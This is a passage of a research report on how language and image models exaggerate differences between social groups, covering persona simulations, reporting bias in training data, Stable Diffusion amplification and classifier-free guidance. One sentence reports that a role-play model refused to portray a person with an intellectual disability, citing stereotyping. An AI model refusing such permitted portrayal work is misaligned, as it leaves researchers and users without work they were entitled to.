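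Fewer marked words may not mean a better portrayal, because a surname can fail to convey the group. Some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France. Lutz and colleagues also collected survey answers, which help distinguish a better portrayal from a weaker signal of the group. When the prompt named the group, the interview format brought OLMo-2-7B's answers closer to those of real Americans, lowering the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12. With surnames, the distance stayed at 0.14 in every format. The interview format therefore appears to have improved the portrayal in that model, while surnames may only have weakened the signal.

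Two of the largest models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, generally had the most marked words and the least varied texts, and OLMo-2-7B did best. These rankings rest on the strong assumption that self-descriptions should not reveal race or gender at all. Lutz and colleagues cite research that found little evidence of differences by race or gender in real self-descriptions, but they collected none themselves. *Building the Ipseome* (2026) argues that research on identity should start from what people write about themselves. Such texts would supply the baseline missing from this comparison.

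Other comparisons suggest that models also make their characters too cheerful. For *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), ten specialists in human-computer interaction with little experience of the task each wrote one fictional user. Participants found ten AI-written users clearer and more informative than these, but also more positive and more stereotypical. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) shows that the tone becomes more positive as a model invents more of the details. Words such as "proud", "family" and "heritage" are prominent in the longest profiles.

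Word counts also miss portraits that a model refuses to write. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that the role-play model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, on the grounds that this could stereotype a vulnerable group.

### Members and their imitators

Wang and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 for the views of a person with impaired vision, made the most extensive comparison with human writing. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities, to answer open-ended questions either as members of a group or as outsiders imitating one. They then collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and removed explicit identity words so that these could not affect the results.

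The researchers used six measures to decide which human answers the models' text resembled more. Some were based on shared words, some on meaning and some on a five-point rating of each answer. With four models, there were 24 comparisons per question. The table shows how many of them found the model's text significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

| Persona | What life is like in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
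|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

The table includes only the identities that stood out, so it makes the problem look more common than it is. The effect did not appear on tasks with less room for personal views, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues suggest that it arises where outsiders write about a group more than its members do. That would explain why White people, who seldom remark on their own race, are at the top of the first column.

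A model can also resemble outsiders without exaggerating group differences. If outsiders' imitations are more alike than members' accounts, a model that writes generic text will be closer to the imitations on some measures, even when the imitations and accounts have the same average content. The measure that compares average ratings avoids this problem, and using six measures makes it less likely that one artefact explains all the results.

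The evidence on variety is more direct. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people from the groups they portrayed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five rating categories in 100 answers. Asked what being non-binary is like, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't close the gap. At 1.4 the text became nonsense, and even then it matched human variety only in its count of unusual words.

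Here too, using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt instead of "a Black man" usually moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, though with exceptions. Names helped less for White men and women.

### When personas interact

Researchers also study how simulated people interact. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey into 500 users of an artificial platform resembling Twitter. Each persona listed facts such as age, religion, party, past vote and hobbies. The persona "hates" any politician or organisation that the respondent rated at 10 or below out of 100, and "loves" any rated at 90 or above.

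Before the personas met, the researchers asked them to rate both parties. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other was 15 points wider than the same respondents' gap in the survey. Removing the statements about love and hate alone brought the gap back to the survey's level. But the personas still credited their own party with nearly every virtue and the other with nearly every vice until the researchers also removed party membership.

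On the platform, each user read posts, chose whether to share one and then decided whether to follow its author. With full personas, almost no users followed a member of the other party. Among real American legislators on Twitter, 21.5% of links cross party lines, and the simulated network approached that figure as the researchers removed party membership and past votes from the personas. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies made little difference, so the segregation came mainly from each user's private instructions.

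No version of the personas matched every benchmark. With all three kinds of partisan statement removed, 46% of Democratic personas were willing to follow a Republican, while 33% of real liberals in an older Twitter study followed conservatives. For Republicans, the figures were 22% and 20%. The benchmarks are rough because they describe legislators and people who follow politicians, not ordinary users.

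The experiment shows how caricatures of individuals can produce a caricature of a society. It doesn't show that interaction makes the caricatures worse, because the personas were already polarised before they interacted. Some of that polarisation may come from the wording of the personas rather than from the model. "You hate Donald Trump" is stronger than the strong dislike expressed by a rating of 10 out of 100, so a model that acts on that sentence will exaggerate the original survey answer.

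### Whether the prompt asks for what is distinctive

A general objection is that models may emphasise a trait because the prompt mentions it. Someone told only that a speaker is "a 70-year-old farmer" may reasonably infer that age and farming matter. The philosopher Paul Grice described this expectation as a maxim that speakers should be relevant. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues criticise the models for breaking the maxim, since only women's descriptions contained "independent", which implies that independence in a woman is worth remarking on. But the maxim can also be used to defend the models, because a cooperative writer will use a trait the user mentions, much as people who caption photographs mention what is unusual.

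Several findings support the objection. *CoMPosT* scores fell when the topic gave GPT-4 something else to write about. The interview format, which presents race and gender as answers to routine questions, reduced stereotyping even though the model received the same facts. People respond to such prompts similarly. In the study that supplied the human baseline for *Marked Personas*, participants who were asked to imagine being Black wrote the most stereotyped descriptions.

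Leaving out the label is one way to test the objection. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real users of X and compared each simulated reply with the person's own reply to the same post. In one condition, the models received only a label scoring the user's political leaning. In the other, they received the username, biography and 30 past posts, with no stated leaning. The posts distorted the replies more than the label did. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral with the label but only 13% with the posts.

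The models also overused partisan symbols in the second condition. About 4% of the real replies contained a hashtag, compared with more than 49% of Mistral's. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. The prompt didn't ask the models to portray "a Republican", so such a request can't explain this. But it did tell them to use the biography and posts as a guide to tone and priorities, and all the posts came from a collection about the 2024 election. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a person's wider posting history might have given different results.

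Another test is to tell the model that a trait is irrelevant. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described users as liking or avoiding risk and asked which of two phone cases they would pick, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. When the prompt also stated a preference for one kind of colour, the user's attitude to risk had almost no effect on the choice. When it stated that the user had no consistent preference, changing the attitude to risk often still shifted the choice noticeably. This happened in 38% to 76% of 477 tests of this and a similar pair of traits, depending on the model.

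The models could correctly report that the user had no colour preference, so misunderstanding the prompt doesn't explain the result. Compliance doesn't explain it either, since the prompt gave no reason to link risk with colour. Ren and colleagues studied personal traits, not social groups, but the design would transfer easily. A researcher could state that the farmer has no particular feelings about technology and check whether the farmer's comments on computers still differ from a city dweller's. The same prompt should include a question where farming does matter, to check that the model hasn't simply ignored the farmer's occupation.

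If a model exaggerates group differences because it follows the persona prompt too strongly, it should put the groups in the right order but too far apart, and reducing all its reactions by the same factor should fix most of the error. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tried a correction of this kind on survey answers from small open models. Choosing the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas could make its answers less like those of real people, and adjusting the temperature reversed most of that effect. Errors in the order of the groups remained. Excessive compliance with the prompt may therefore explain much of the exaggerated distance between groups, but the ordering errors suggest that the models represent the groups inaccurately.

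The most direct evidence would come from asking the same model two kinds of question, as Tversky and Kahneman asked people about Hollywood actresses. The model would write a few hundred portraits of elderly farmers and, in separate requests, estimate how many elderly farmers own a smartphone, go to church or distrust computers. If its estimates were accurate but its portraits were not, the exaggeration would come from how it responds to a request for a character. If both were wrong in the same direction, that request could not fully explain the exaggeration. Part of this test has already been done for American political parties. The models that Jeoung and colleagues studied usually placed the parties too far apart even when asked only where each one stands.

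## What the training data say about groups, and what fitting adds

Any of these exaggerations could already have been in the models' training data. To check, researchers must count the same trait in a model's output and in its training data, which most companies keep private. The evidence therefore comes mainly from a few open models. One of the most detailed comparisons uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

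### How far Stable Diffusion departs from its training pictures

Seshadri and colleagues measured how far each of 62 jobs was from an even split between women and men. For each job, they compared 500 training pictures whose captions named it with the pictures they generated from four prompts. If T is the percentage of women in the training pictures and G is the percentage in the generated ones, then

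amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample but 2.6% of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for "a photo of the face of an engineer". The generated share is 18 points further from 50%, and that difference is the amplification. When mostly male jobs become more male and mostly female jobs become more female, the gap between them also widens. Women are 17.6% of mechanics and 88.8% of nurses in the training sample, but 1.6% and 100% in the images generated from equivalent prompts, so the gap grows from 71 points to 98.

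Amplification averaged 12.57 points across jobs and prompts. Seshadri and colleagues doubted that this comparison was fair, because the captions are very different from the prompts. The prompts never mention gender, but 59.5% of the captions do, counting first names. Captions also use job titles in other senses. A "president" in the training data may run a local business association, while the model usually draws a head of state.

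They therefore kept the generated pictures but compared them with different training pictures. In one version, they dropped every caption that indicated gender. In another, they used software that scores text similarity to pick the 500 captions for each job that most resembled the prompt. They also combined the two methods.

| Training pictures compared | Average amplification | Range across the four prompts |
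|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the job | 12.57 points | 10.24 to 17.57 |
| Captions without gender | 8.66 points | 6.49 to 13.58 |
| Captions resembling the prompt | 6.76 points | 3.59 to 12.62 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points | 1.11 to 8.72 |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, which removed the mismatch altogether, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. The test is easy for captions that state a gender, since the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't, the amplification was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures are small but statistically different from zero.

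### Why neutral prompts produce more lopsided pictures

The captions create this effect because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics indicate gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 176 of women and 824 of men. At those rates, removing the pictures whose captions indicate gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men, so the share of women falls from 17.6% to 8.9%. The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a model that had perfectly learned which pictures go with which captions would draw about 9% women and would seem to have halved their share.

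The training data include female mechanics, but mostly under captions that mention gender, such as "smiling young female mechanic". The model learns a separate mix of pictures for each kind of caption. Even if it learns every mix accurately, it can draw too few women when a prompt doesn't mention gender.

This can produce exaggeration even if the model doesn't compare groups, because the people who wrote the captions already did so when they decided that a woman repairing a car was worth mentioning.

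### Whether the captions clear the model

The result means that little of the exaggeration comes from fitting, the process in which the model learns to match its training data. But someone who asks for pictures of a mechanic still gets a smaller share of women than the training pictures of mechanics contain. The finding mainly changes where developers should look for a remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the captions to resemble what users type.

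Some amplification also remains unexplained. With both restrictions in place, the amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of". It was statistically distinguishable from zero for the portrait and "at work" prompts, but not for the face and "smiling" prompts.

The paper's detailed results for engineers are less reassuring than its opening illustration, in which dropping the captions that mention gender removes the whole difference between the training images and the generated ones. Across two versions of Stable Diffusion and four prompts, women were less than 3% of the generated engineers in seven of the eight combinations, well below the illustration's 10% for captions without gender.

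The averages also leave out jobs that switched from mostly male to mostly female or the reverse, because the formula measures only the distance from an even split. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the face prompt, 14 of the 62 jobs switched. Women were 30% of surgeons in the training pictures and 83% in the output. Such reversals show that the model can depart a long way from its training data without exaggerating the differences in it.

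The software used to choose similar captions may itself be biased, rating captions of stereotypical workers as closer to the prompt. That would make the baseline more lopsided and understate the remaining amplification. Some of that amplification may also come from CLIP, the component that interprets the prompt, which the study could not examine because CLIP's training data are private.

### What writers leave unsaid

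Captions are one case of a wider problem called reporting bias, in which the frequency of things in text differs from their frequency in the world. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

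Gordon and Van Durme explain that people write about what interests them and leave out what readers already know. For example, they mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. The same habit affects how writers describe groups. "Red hair" appeared 64% as often as "brown hair", a far higher ratio than in the population.

A model that copies text faithfully can therefore overstate a rare trait. Suppose that 10% of one group and 2% of another have some trait, and that writers mention it for half of the people who have it but mention its absence for only 5% of the people who lack it. Of 1,000 descriptions of the first group, 50 mention the trait and 45 mention its absence, so a reader who counted only these statements would estimate that 53% of the group has it. The same calculation gives 17% for the second group, so the gap between the groups grows from 8 percentage points to 36.

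Here the writers treated both groups alike. The odds of the trait rose about tenfold in each, so the odds ratio between the groups did not change. The result still looks like representativeness weighting, which also raises the share of rare diagnostic traits. A trait equally rare in both groups would distinguish the two explanations, because reporting bias would raise its share but representativeness weighting would not.

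Reporting bias can also work against a stereotype. If readers expect a nurse to be a woman, writers have more reason to mention that a particular nurse is a man. Texts that state a nurse's gender will then make nurses seem more evenly split than they are, while texts that leave it out will mostly describe women. Whether a model exaggerates the difference may depend on which kind of text its prompt resembles.

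Language models can partly recover what writers omit. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that texts mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. According to a summary in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), Shwartz and Choi found in 2020 that language models were better than earlier methods at judging common but unspoken facts, but still overestimated very rare ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues found that larger models, including GPT-3, matched human judgments of typical colours much better than smaller ones did, so they were evidently doing more than counting which words appear together.

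Facts about social groups are harder to recover this way. A banana's usual colour is uncontroversial, and many sources imply it. Few texts state what share of mechanics are women, and a model can't infer that share from the absence of a remark unless it has also learned when people make such remarks.

### Language models and their source texts

Even determining what a text collection contains is difficult, because different counts can give opposite results. *ROBBIE* (2023) shows that "female" appears in more documents than "male" in most of the training collections it covers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of the same name, reports that pronouns such as "he" appear in more documents than pronouns such as "she". These results could both arise if writers treat men as the default, often writing "he" but seldom needing to specify "male". *ROBBIE* found no strong evidence that a model's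 biases directly reflect how often such terms occur.

*The Pile* (2021), which documents a large open collection of text, counts which words occur in the same sentence. It finds that "military" and "criminal" are associated more with "he", and "married" and "little" more with "she". To see what fitting adds, researchers need to make this kind of count for specific groups in both the training data and a model's output.

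Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the gender associations of 220 jobs in a model's training data with those in its output. They sampled up to 100,000 documents per job from Dolma, the text collection used to train the open language model OLMo 7B, and counted the male and female words in sentences that mention the job. Only 28 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the base model, which was trained only to predict text, complete neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", as well as some positive and negative ones.

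The paper's main measure is again the distance from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. It averaged 0.25 in Dolma (a 75% to 25% split) and 0.35 in the base model's output (85% to 15%), so the amplification would be 10 percentage points, close to the first estimate for Stable Diffusion. The paper's scores for separate sectors suggest a smaller rise, from a simple average of 0.20 to 0.26, with increases in 21 of the 22 sectors.

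The two sets of counts also follow different rules, which may explain much of the rise. In Dolma, Thaler and colleagues counted every gendered word in the relevant sentences. In the output, they classified whole texts as male or female and discarded any that contained words of both kinds. Suppose that each text has two gendered words, and that each word independently has a 75% chance of being male. Then 56% of the texts are all male, 6% are all female and the rest are mixed. Discarding the mixed texts lowers the female share from 25% to 10%, so the distance from an even split grows from 0.25 to 0.40 even though the words were generated at the same rates.

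Gendered words in a real text often refer to the same person, so the distortion would usually be smaller than in this example. But it is in the same direction as the reported amplification and could account for all of it. A fair test would apply the same rule to the training documents and the output.

The share of women fell in most sectors, so part of the change was a general shift towards men. It fell by nearly 16 percentage points in farming, fishing and forestry but rose by almost 3 in cleaning, which widened the gap between those sectors. Thaler and colleagues call a rise in women's share "amplification" and a fall "de-amplification", even when the fall makes a mostly male job more male.

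A newer model in the same family showed the opposite tendency. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that the base version of OLMo 3 7B wrote about women more often than American labour statistics would predict for nearly all of 84 jobs. They didn't compare its output with its pretraining text, so this result can't show what fitting added. The difference between the two models' results may also be due to the prompt as much as the model. They had the base model continue a first-person description, which may resemble a different part of the training text from an opening such as "the engineer".

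Simple counts also failed to predict how training on examples of instructions and answers would change OLMo 3. The odds of a female character more than doubled, even though female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in those examples and mentions of the jobs studied were mostly male.

### Diseases and the unstated default

Medical text shows more directly how a count can be distorted when writers leave the default unstated. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) searched RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), for 18 diseases and looked for racial terms within 50 words on either side. Only about 8% of the disease mentions had one. Of the racial terms found, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the American population, and 38% to White people, who make up 58%.

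Some of the Black total may come from "black" used as a colour. Hansen and colleagues also point to a "white default", in which writers name a patient's race mainly when the patient isn't White. If so, a model asked to state the patient's race in a case report would draw on the small part of the text where Black patients are overrepresented, and a model not asked to state it would draw on the rest. The pattern is reversed for the mechanics' captions, where the neutral prompt leads to the more stereotyped material.

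Hansen and colleagues compared these counts with published results on case reports that GPT-4 wrote for the same diseases. For hypertension, lupus and several other diseases, GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients by more than the RedPajama text did. For tuberculosis, it overrepresented Hispanic patients, although the text underrepresented them. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in, and the differences could come from other text or from later training. Still, the tuberculosis result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply copied these word counts.

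One way around such problems is to train similar models on different collections of text and compare them. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) does this with versions of BERT, an older language model, trained on Wikipedia or on web pages. The web pages were more negative about most of the social groups studied. The paper presents two suspicions, that such differences cause the models' biases and that larger models pick them up better.

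### Filters and rewritten captions

Developers rarely train on everything they collect, and each choice about what to keep creates a new baseline for measuring exaggeration. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of lifeguards, 400 of women and 600 of men. If a filter for sexual content removes 30% of the women's pictures and 5% of the men's, 280 pictures of women and 570 of men remain, and the share of women falls from 40% to 33%. A model that drew 33% women would exaggerate the gender gap relative to the original collection but match the pictures it was trained on.

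OpenAI described a problem of this kind in its 2022 account of how it prepared the data for DALL-E 2. Its filters for sexual and violent pictures had removed more pictures of women than of men, so the company reweighted the remaining pictures to compensate.

Filters for visual quality could have a similar effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained longer than version 1.4 on a subset of LAION chosen for its attractive pictures. If women in some job are rarer in that subset than in LAION as a whole, the filter's effect will look like amplification by the model when its images are compared with all of LAION. The effect seems small, since the first estimate of amplification was 12.07 points for version 1.5 and 12.57 for version 1.4.

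Rewriting the captions doesn't change the pictures, but it changes which ones match a neutral prompt. If captions indicated gender equally often for female and male mechanics, whether 10% or 90% of the time, women would still make up 17.6% of the pictures whose captions don't indicate gender.

Captions written by software may omit the same details that people leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined how often captions count objects, describe positions, mention what is absent or refer to time. Such details were scarce in LAION, where only about 1.7% of captions counted something visible in the picture, and they often remained scarce in captions written by a language model. Larger collections didn't solve the problem, because people keep leaving out the same things.

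Changing the instructions did help. Captions written under the instructions from two newer captioning projects had two to three times as many counts and descriptions of position as captions written for the same pictures under an older project's instructions. Kamath and colleagues didn't study gender or race, but their result suggests that a developer who wants captions to mention gender evenly should ask for that explicitly.

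### Why a good fit keeps the ratios

In theory, fitting should add nothing, because a model scores best in training when its probabilities match the data. Suppose that 25% of the people in some set of examples are women and that the model has no further clues. If it gives a woman the probability q, the usual penalty averages

−0.25 × ln(q) − 0.75 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.56, when q is 25%. It rises to 0.65 when q is 10% and to 0.69 when q is 50%. A model that exaggerated the majority would give women too low a probability, and further training would push q back up. The same holds for each word that a language model predicts.

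Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reach the same result in a less obvious way. They start with random noise and remove it in steps. During training, they see pictures with noise added and try to recover the originals, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The best guess is then the average of all the pictures that could lie beneath the noise, with more weight on the likelier ones. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, give the formula that turns this guess into a direction for the next step:

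direction = (best guess − noisy picture) / (noise level)²

A toy example shows why these steps keep the ratio. Suppose each picture is a single number, −1 for a woman and +1 for a man, and 25% are women. Under heavy noise, the best guess of the original number is close to the average, 0.5. As the noise fades, the guess moves towards −1 for low numbers and +1 for high ones. The steps keep the numbers in order, so the lowest quarter of the starting points end at −1 and the rest at +1, which makes the output 25% women again.

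Both arguments assume a perfect fit, which no real model achieves. But a poor fit can shrink group differences rather than exaggerate them. For example, a model that couldn't tell mechanics from nurses would give both jobs the same share of women.

Roos and colleagues tested real generators by training small ones on data whose imbalance they had set. In one dataset, 90% of the pictures of each handwritten digit had that digit's assigned background colour. The generators received the digit as a label, so captioning habits could not distort the comparison. At low guidance and with few steps, the output was less imbalanced than the data. This is consistent with other tests, which find that output roughly matches the data when guidance is off.

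The same experiments also suggest that fitting itself may add some amplification. Roos and colleagues argue that the distribution a model has learned is the one it produces when it takes a very large number of sampling steps. In their test with ten digits, the output became more lopsided than the data as the number of steps grew. The sampling method, which injected fresh noise along the way, could also be responsible.

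### Why classifiers exaggerate

The idea that models amplify bias came partly from research on programs that label pictures, which is a different task from generation. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that models predicting several labels for a picture at once, including gender, amplified biases in their training data. A labelling program usually has to give one answer per picture, and the most common answer is the most likely to be right.

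Suppose a program must label the gender of 100 mechanics, 20 of them women, from their pictures. Half the pictures of each gender are clear, and it labels those correctly. The other half are too blurred to give any clue, so it labels all of them as men. It therefore labels only 10% of the mechanics as women, although 20% are.

The same program then labels pictures of 100 nurses, 90 of them women. It labels the clear pictures correctly and calls everyone in the blurred ones a woman, so the share labeled as women is 95%, up from the true 90%. The gap between the jobs grows from 70 points to 85.

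| | Mechanics labelled as women | Nurses labelled as women | Gap | Correct labels for mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 20% | 90% | 70 points | – |
| Likeliest label for blurred pictures | 10% | 95% | 85 points | 90% |
| Random label in the true proportions | 20% | 90% | 70 points | 84% |

The bottom row shows the result when the program samples its labels at random, as a generator samples its pictures. As with simulated survey answers, the shares stay right on average but accuracy falls. A labelling program can therefore be more accurate if it exaggerates group differences. A generator has no single correct answer to find, so it gains nothing by always drawing the most likely person. Random sampling keeps the shares right on average, but a language model loses this advantage if it always picks the most likely next word.

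The programs in this example have the true shares, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the rule they use to pick an answer. Real classifiers can also learn the shares inaccurately. Hall and colleagues studied this in 2022 by adding artificial biases to a classification task and testing how the data, the training and the model affected amplification.

This matters when developers use software to rewrite a generator's training captions. If a captioning program can't determine the gender of a mechanic in overalls, it will tend to write "man". The generator then learns from captions that already exaggerate, and it can reproduce that exaggeration without adding to it.

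### Training on generated pictures

Generated pictures are now part of the web, so future models may learn partly from the output of earlier ones. If a model keeps the ratios in its data, its successors will on average keep them too. Chance mostly harms rare groups. A group with a 2% share has about a 13% probability of being absent from a random set of 100 pictures, and a model that learned only from that set could not bring the group back.

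A model that amplifies group differences can do more damage, because the effect compounds when later models train on its output. If a model squares the odds and its training pictures show 25% women, or one woman for every three men, it draws one woman for every nine men, or 10%. A second such model trained only on those pictures draws one woman for every 81 men, or about 1.2%.

Real pictures slow this process. If half of each new training set is real pictures, 25% of them of women, and the other half comes from the previous model, the share of women levels off at about 14% in the training set and about 2.5% in the output. The real pictures keep women from disappearing, but the output is still far more lopsided than the first model's. A researcher who compared the latest model only with its own training set would find a gap of about 11 points and miss a similar drop that earlier models had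 already caused in that set.

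## Guidance and other sampling settings in image generators

A model can accurately learn each group's share of its training pictures and still exaggerate the differences between groups, because developers and users rarely sample directly from the distribution it has learned. They apply guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely, and choose how many steps the generator takes and how much fresh noise it adds along the way. These settings can change the share of women in the output even when the trained model stays the same.

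### How guidance works

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The direction of each step is the slope of the logarithm of probability, so it points towards pictures that are more probable at that level of noise. The trained network computes this direction for pictures that match the prompt or, if the prompt is empty, for pictures in general.

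Following the prompted direction alone tends to produce incoherent pictures that match the prompt poorly. Other kinds of generator could remedy this with low-temperature sampling, which is related to sharpening and gives up variety for quality. Ho and Salimans (2022) explain in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the obvious versions of low-temperature sampling produced blurry pictures in diffusion models.

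Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, instead used a classifier trained to recognise what a noisy picture shows. At each step, the program finds the small changes that would make the classifier more confident that the picture shows, for example, a corgi. It multiplies those changes by a chosen scale and adds them to the model's usual changes. With a model that received no labels and a scale of 1, the classifier gave the desired class a probability of about 50%, but the pictures didn't look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the pictures match the class.

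In a model that received labels, classifier guidance at a scale of 10 made the pictures more realistic but less varied. Precision, a measure of realism, rose from 0.69 to 0.88, while recall, a measure of how much of the real variety the pictures cover, fell from 0.63 to 0.32.

Ho and Salimans then found a way to do without the classifier, and their method is now standard. During training, they deleted the label from some examples at random, so that one network learned to work both with and without it. At each step of generation, the network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty one, the null prompt. The program combines the results:

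guided direction = prompted direction + (w − 1) × (prompted direction − unprompted direction)

Here w is the guidance scale, and guidance is off when w is 1. When w is 2, the program adds the difference between the two directions once, which moves the picture further from what the model would draw without a prompt.

### The link to the stereotype formula

Each direction is the slope of a logarithm, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Write p(x|y) for the probability of picture x given prompt y, and p(x) for its probability without a prompt. The guided direction is then the slope of the logarithm of

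p(x|y) × [p(x|y) / p(x)]^(w − 1)

Rescaling this expression so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the intended distribution, which *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes in the same form. This formula is also the one for representativeness weighting, with w − 1 in place of θ. Here the group is the pictures that match the prompt, and the reference group is the pictures the model generates without a prompt. A trait gains weight if it is more common with the prompt than without it.

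Papers define the guidance scale differently. Ho and Salimans use 0 for no guidance, so their scale of 1 is a w of 2 in this report. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) uses both conventions, one for classifier guidance and the other for its own formula. For classifier guidance, the conversion also depends on whether the model already receives the label. A classifier scale of 1 corresponds to a w of 2 if it does and a w of 1 if it does not.

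For a trait with two values, the formula is again simplest in odds:

guided odds = odds for the prompt × (odds for the prompt / odds without a prompt)^(w − 1)

Suppose that 60% of the people in unprompted pictures are women, or odds of 1.5 women per man. A job with 25% women has odds of one third. At a scale of 2, guidance changes the job's odds to (1/3)² / 1.5, or about 0.074, and the share of women falls to about 7%. The table compares this with sharpening.

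| Women without guidance | With guidance at a scale of 2 | With sharpening at a power of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | 10% |
| 55% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The two accounts differ on the job with 55% women. Sharpening raises the share of women because they are already the majority, but guidance lowers it because women are less common in that job than in unprompted pictures. In this example, guidance lowers the share of women in every job where it is below 60%.

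### Pictures differ in more than gender

These figures assume that the pictures differ only by gender. In practice, guidance reweights whole pictures, and clothes, tools and poses also make a picture more or less distinctive of the prompt. The next example, also invented, keeps women at 60% of unprompted pictures and 25% of pictures of mechanics, but also distinguishes pictures of people at work from plain portraits.

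| Picture | Share without a prompt | Share for "mechanic" | Ratio | Share at a scale of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at work | 1% | 20% | 20 | 52% |
| Woman in a plain portrait | 59% | 5% | 0.08 | under 0.1% |
| Man at work | 10% | 60% | 6 | 47% |
| Man in a plain portrait | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 1% |

The share of women now rises from 25% to 52%, whereas in the simpler calculation it fell to 7%. Women with spanners hardly ever appear in pictures generated without a prompt, so a picture of one is a very strong sign of the prompt. Plain portraits almost disappear, so the pictures are much less varied.

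Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, prove that the intended distribution keeps its group shares at every scale if, roughly, scores for how well each picture fits the prompt have the same distribution in every group. Equal averages are not enough, because the formula raises the scores to a power, which gives the highest scores extra influence.

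### What guided samplers draw

In practice, samplers don't draw from the intended distribution even when the network is perfect, because the reweighting formula describes finished pictures but the program applies it separately at every noise level. Reweighting noisy pictures produces a different distribution from reweighting finished pictures and then adding noise.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove that guided samplers can produce less variety than the guidance formula implies, and that the shortfall depends on the sampler. In their example, each picture is a single number drawn from a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41 without a prompt and 1 with one. At a guidance scale of 5, the formula implies a standard deviation of 0.58. DDPM, a common sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, gives 0.47, and DDIM, which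 adds none, gives 0.25. Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution.

In another of their examples, two classes of picture hardly overlap. The intended distribution is then almost the same as the unguided one, because each picture already clearly belongs to its class. But under heavy noise the classes blur together, and guidance shifts the pictures anyway. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a related analysis of two clusters in which the guided average overshoots and the spread shrinks, which together amount to caricature.

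*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) derives the exact distribution of pictures from a guided sampler that adds no fresh noise. It is the distribution the guidance formula implies, multiplied by a penalty for each picture. The penalty adds up the squared difference between the prompted and unprompted directions along the path that leads to the picture. Pictures are therefore rarer than the formula implies when their paths cross regions where the two directions differ greatly. In a toy model, samples closely matched this prediction.

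The theories disagree about which pictures strong guidance produces. Pfrommer and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that in some settings the output gathers at the edge of the class rather than around its most typical members. In Pfrommer and colleagues' own model, guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each kind of picture from the unprompted average, and it concentrates the output around one prototype, the picture that the program would produce from a starting noise of zero.

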